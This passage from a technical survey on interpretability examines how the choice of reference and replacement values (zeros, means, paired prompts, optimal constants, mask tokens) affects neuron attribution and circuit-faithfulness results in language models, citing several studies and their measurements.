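where each $m$ is an average over the test prompts, $M$ is the whole model and $\varnothing$ is the model with every neuron at its mean. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a circuit completeness of 0. Circuit completeness has nothing to do with whether attributions sum to the right total.

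With paired prompts, a RelP circuit of about 200 neurons came close to perfect on both scores. With a zero reference, RelP again needed fewer neurons than Integrated Gradients, and circuits of individual neurons were again much smaller than circuits built from MLP block outputs. Small neuron circuits therefore don't depend on paired prompts. Arora and colleagues plot the zero-reference results as curves without giving numbers, and don't state how many extra neurons a zero reference requires.

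The unpaired setting also keeps part of the contrast, because $m$ is still the difference between the scores of two verb forms. A neuron that raises both scores equally gets no credit with either reference.

### Testing with means after attributing from zero

The main test replaces activations with means even when the attributions used zero. In the two-neuron model, with means taken over agreement prompts, a circuit that contains only the number neuron has a faithfulness of 1, because the verb neuron stays at its usual value of 2. If the test used zeros, the circuit's faithfulness would be 0.

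The mean test therefore can't detect that the verb neuron is necessary. With a zero reference, this neuron ranks highly, but including it in the circuit doesn't improve the score, so zero-reference circuits may look larger than they need to be. But when a zero-reference circuit scores well, the score can't come from a match between reference and replacement. Such a match can distort deletion tests on images. A circuit with high faithfulness on this test handles what varies between the prompts while the rest of the model stays in an average state, but its neurons may not be able to do the task alone.

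Arora and colleagues repeated the zero-reference test with zeros as the replacement and found the same ranking of methods. They report this check only for the unpaired setting, so it doesn't show how the paired circuits of about 200 neurons would perform.

In another experiment, they asked an instruction-tuned version of the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and explained the sum of its five highest next-token scores. With zero as the reference, the resulting circuits included 12 neurons that appeared for every dataset and at many token positions. The researchers removed them by hand because neurons that are always active seemed to carry no information about the task. A mean reference would have assigned these neurons little credit if their activations are steady, but neither that nor removing them by hand shows whether the model needs them.

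The remaining circuit for the Dallas question had 257 neurons, including a group associated with Texas. Suppressing that group made the model name the capitals of other states. This result supports the Texas label independently of the attribution scores.

### Which components seem important

In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson (2024) explain why a replacement value can exaggerate a component's importance. Replacing an activation deletes information about the prompt, but it can also insert false information that disrupts later layers, an effect they call *spoofing*. To reduce spoofing, they search for the constant that does the least damage to the model's predictions. Every constant deletes all of the component's information about the prompt, so any extra damage from using zero or the mean instead must come from spoofing.

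They tested this on GPT-2 small, an early language model, with sentences in which one of two named people gives something to the other and the model must supply the recipient's name. The paired prompts used different names. For the median component, the optimal constant did 11% as much damage as zero and 33% as much as the mean. The table shows how closely each constant's ranking of the components by damage agreed with the ranking from paired prompts.

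| Replacement | Rank correlation with paired prompts |
|---|---|
| Zero | 0.590 |
| Mean | 0.825 |
| Value from a random prompt | 0.828 |
| Optimal constant | 0.907 |

Zero gives a substantially different ranking from the other replacements. These correlations don't prove that zero is wrong, though, because the paired prompt is also a choice of reference. Li and Janson point out that the paired prompt's activations still contain information about the original prompt, since the two prompts share most of their words.

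Switching only the reference also changed scores on *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for finding circuits. One score measures how far faithfulness is from 1, averaged over circuit sizes, so lower is better. In results that Arora and colleagues reproduce for Llama 3.1, edge attribution patching scored 0.08 with paired prompts as the reference and 0.15 with means. The benchmark also uses paired values as replacements, which probably gave the paired reference an advantage.

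Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, found much less sensitivity to the replacement value. They removed circuits from five models on six tasks, replacing the circuits' values with either zeros or means, and measured the loss of accuracy. The losses under the two replacements had a correlation of 0.97 for circuits of attention heads and MLP blocks, and 0.80 to 0.86 for circuits of neurons. This shows that removing a given circuit does similar damage with either replacement. Because they selected every circuit with paired prompts, it does not show that zero and mean references would select the same circuit.

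The choice of replacement values matters more when researchers keep the circuit and replace everything else. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) found agreement circuits in five models from Pythia, a family of open language models. The circuits kept 89.5% to 93.8% of the models' accuracy when all other connections carried values from altered prompts. When those connections carried zeros instead, accuracy was 33% to 51%.

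They also studied a copying task, using five sets of prompts that differed in how common their words were. They started with the connections found in all five sets' circuits, then added those found in only one. In Pythia-410m, the additions raised accuracy by 45 points with values from altered prompts and 36 points with means, but by only 0.1 points with zeros. The larger models barely worked at all with zeros, so that test had little chance of detecting a benefit. A researcher who used only zeros might therefore wrongly conclude that these connections do nothing.

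*Circuit Condensation* (2026) also suggests that results become more sensitive as the test replaces more of the model. Two of its circuits for completing code documentation scored 0.00 when tested with means, although they were built with paired prompts, while a circuit for the same task in another model scored 0.92. Li and Subramani built their main circuits from the top 10% of components for each prompt, so removing a circuit left most of the model intact. This may explain why zeros and means agreed so well in their tests.

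A commenter on the forum post *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* warns that replacing many components can make a small circuit look faithful because the resulting errors cancel out. The commenter suspects that this affects recent work on neurons but has not checked. The risk seems greatest for methods that search for the set of components with the best test score. Arora and colleagues instead rank neurons by their individual scores, which makes cancellation less likely but doesn't rule it out.

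### What the paired prompt leaves unchanged

The choice of paired prompt determines which work is common to both prompts and so receives little credit. Li and Subramani's tasks include multiple-choice science questions, each paired with the same question with its answer options reordered. Attributions based on this pairing explain why the model answered "B" rather than "C". Components that recall the relevant science may do the same work in both prompts, so the circuit may mostly show how the model finds the letter of the correct option. Using a different science question as the paired prompt would give more credit to recalling facts, but so much else would differ between the prompts that the attributions would be harder to interpret.

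Paired prompts also cancel shared computation less well for large components. An MLP block's output changes if any of its thousands of neurons changes, so the whole block can receive credit even if most of its computation is the same in both prompts. When Li and Subramani built circuits from whole blocks and attention heads, removing another task's circuit hurt performance on a task almost as much as removing its own. When they used individual neurons, removing the task's own circuit hurt performance far more than removing another task's.

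*Induction Meets Biology* (2026) compared several kinds of pair in ESM-3, a model of protein sequences. The choice of pair affected the size of the circuit for detecting repeated sequences more than its core mechanism. This is encouraging where good pairs exist, but Li and Janson warn that suitable pairs may be difficult or impossible to construct for some tasks, especially more general behaviors.

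### References for the words in a prompt

Attribution to the words themselves also needs a reference, and text has no obvious equivalent of a black image. In 2017, Sundararajan and colleagues recommended an embedding of all zeros. They argued that training tends to give unimportant words embeddings close to zero, so zero represents a completely unimportant word. They acknowledged that the all-zero embedding is not a valid input, since no word has it.

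*How do Decisions Emerge across Layers in Neural Models?* (2020) finds no clear pattern in its Integrated Gradients scores and suggests that the zero reference was the cause. *Sequential Integrated Gradients* (2023) objects that an all-zero embedding could lie close to that of a real word. It says the same of the padding token, which fills unused space after a short text, because the model never learns a meaning for it. The paper prefers the mask token, which models such as BERT learn to replace with a suitable word.

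*Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients* (2024) supports using the mask token as the reference by checking whether the output there is near zero. For sequences of 100 tokens, the output was 0.07 with mask tokens and 1.12 with padding. For a single token, it was 1.36 with the mask token and 1.40 with padding, so the mask token's advantage depended on text length. A near-zero output is also weak evidence that a reference lacks information, as the earlier searches for neutral images showed.

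Many current language models predict the next token and are trained without a mask token. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) argues that these models have no learned representation of a missing word, and that zero and padding embeddings are unlike anything in their training data. The paper's own model learns to fill in masked tokens at every position, which makes the mask token a more natural reference. Training covers only the two ends of the path from the mask token to the real word. The embeddings in between blend the two, although the paper says the path passes through states the model was trained on.

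Another sentence can serve as the reference if its tokens line up with those of the original. With "The parent" as the reference for "The parents", the noun receives all the credit and "The" receives none. Both ends of the path are real text, although the points between them are still blends of the two.
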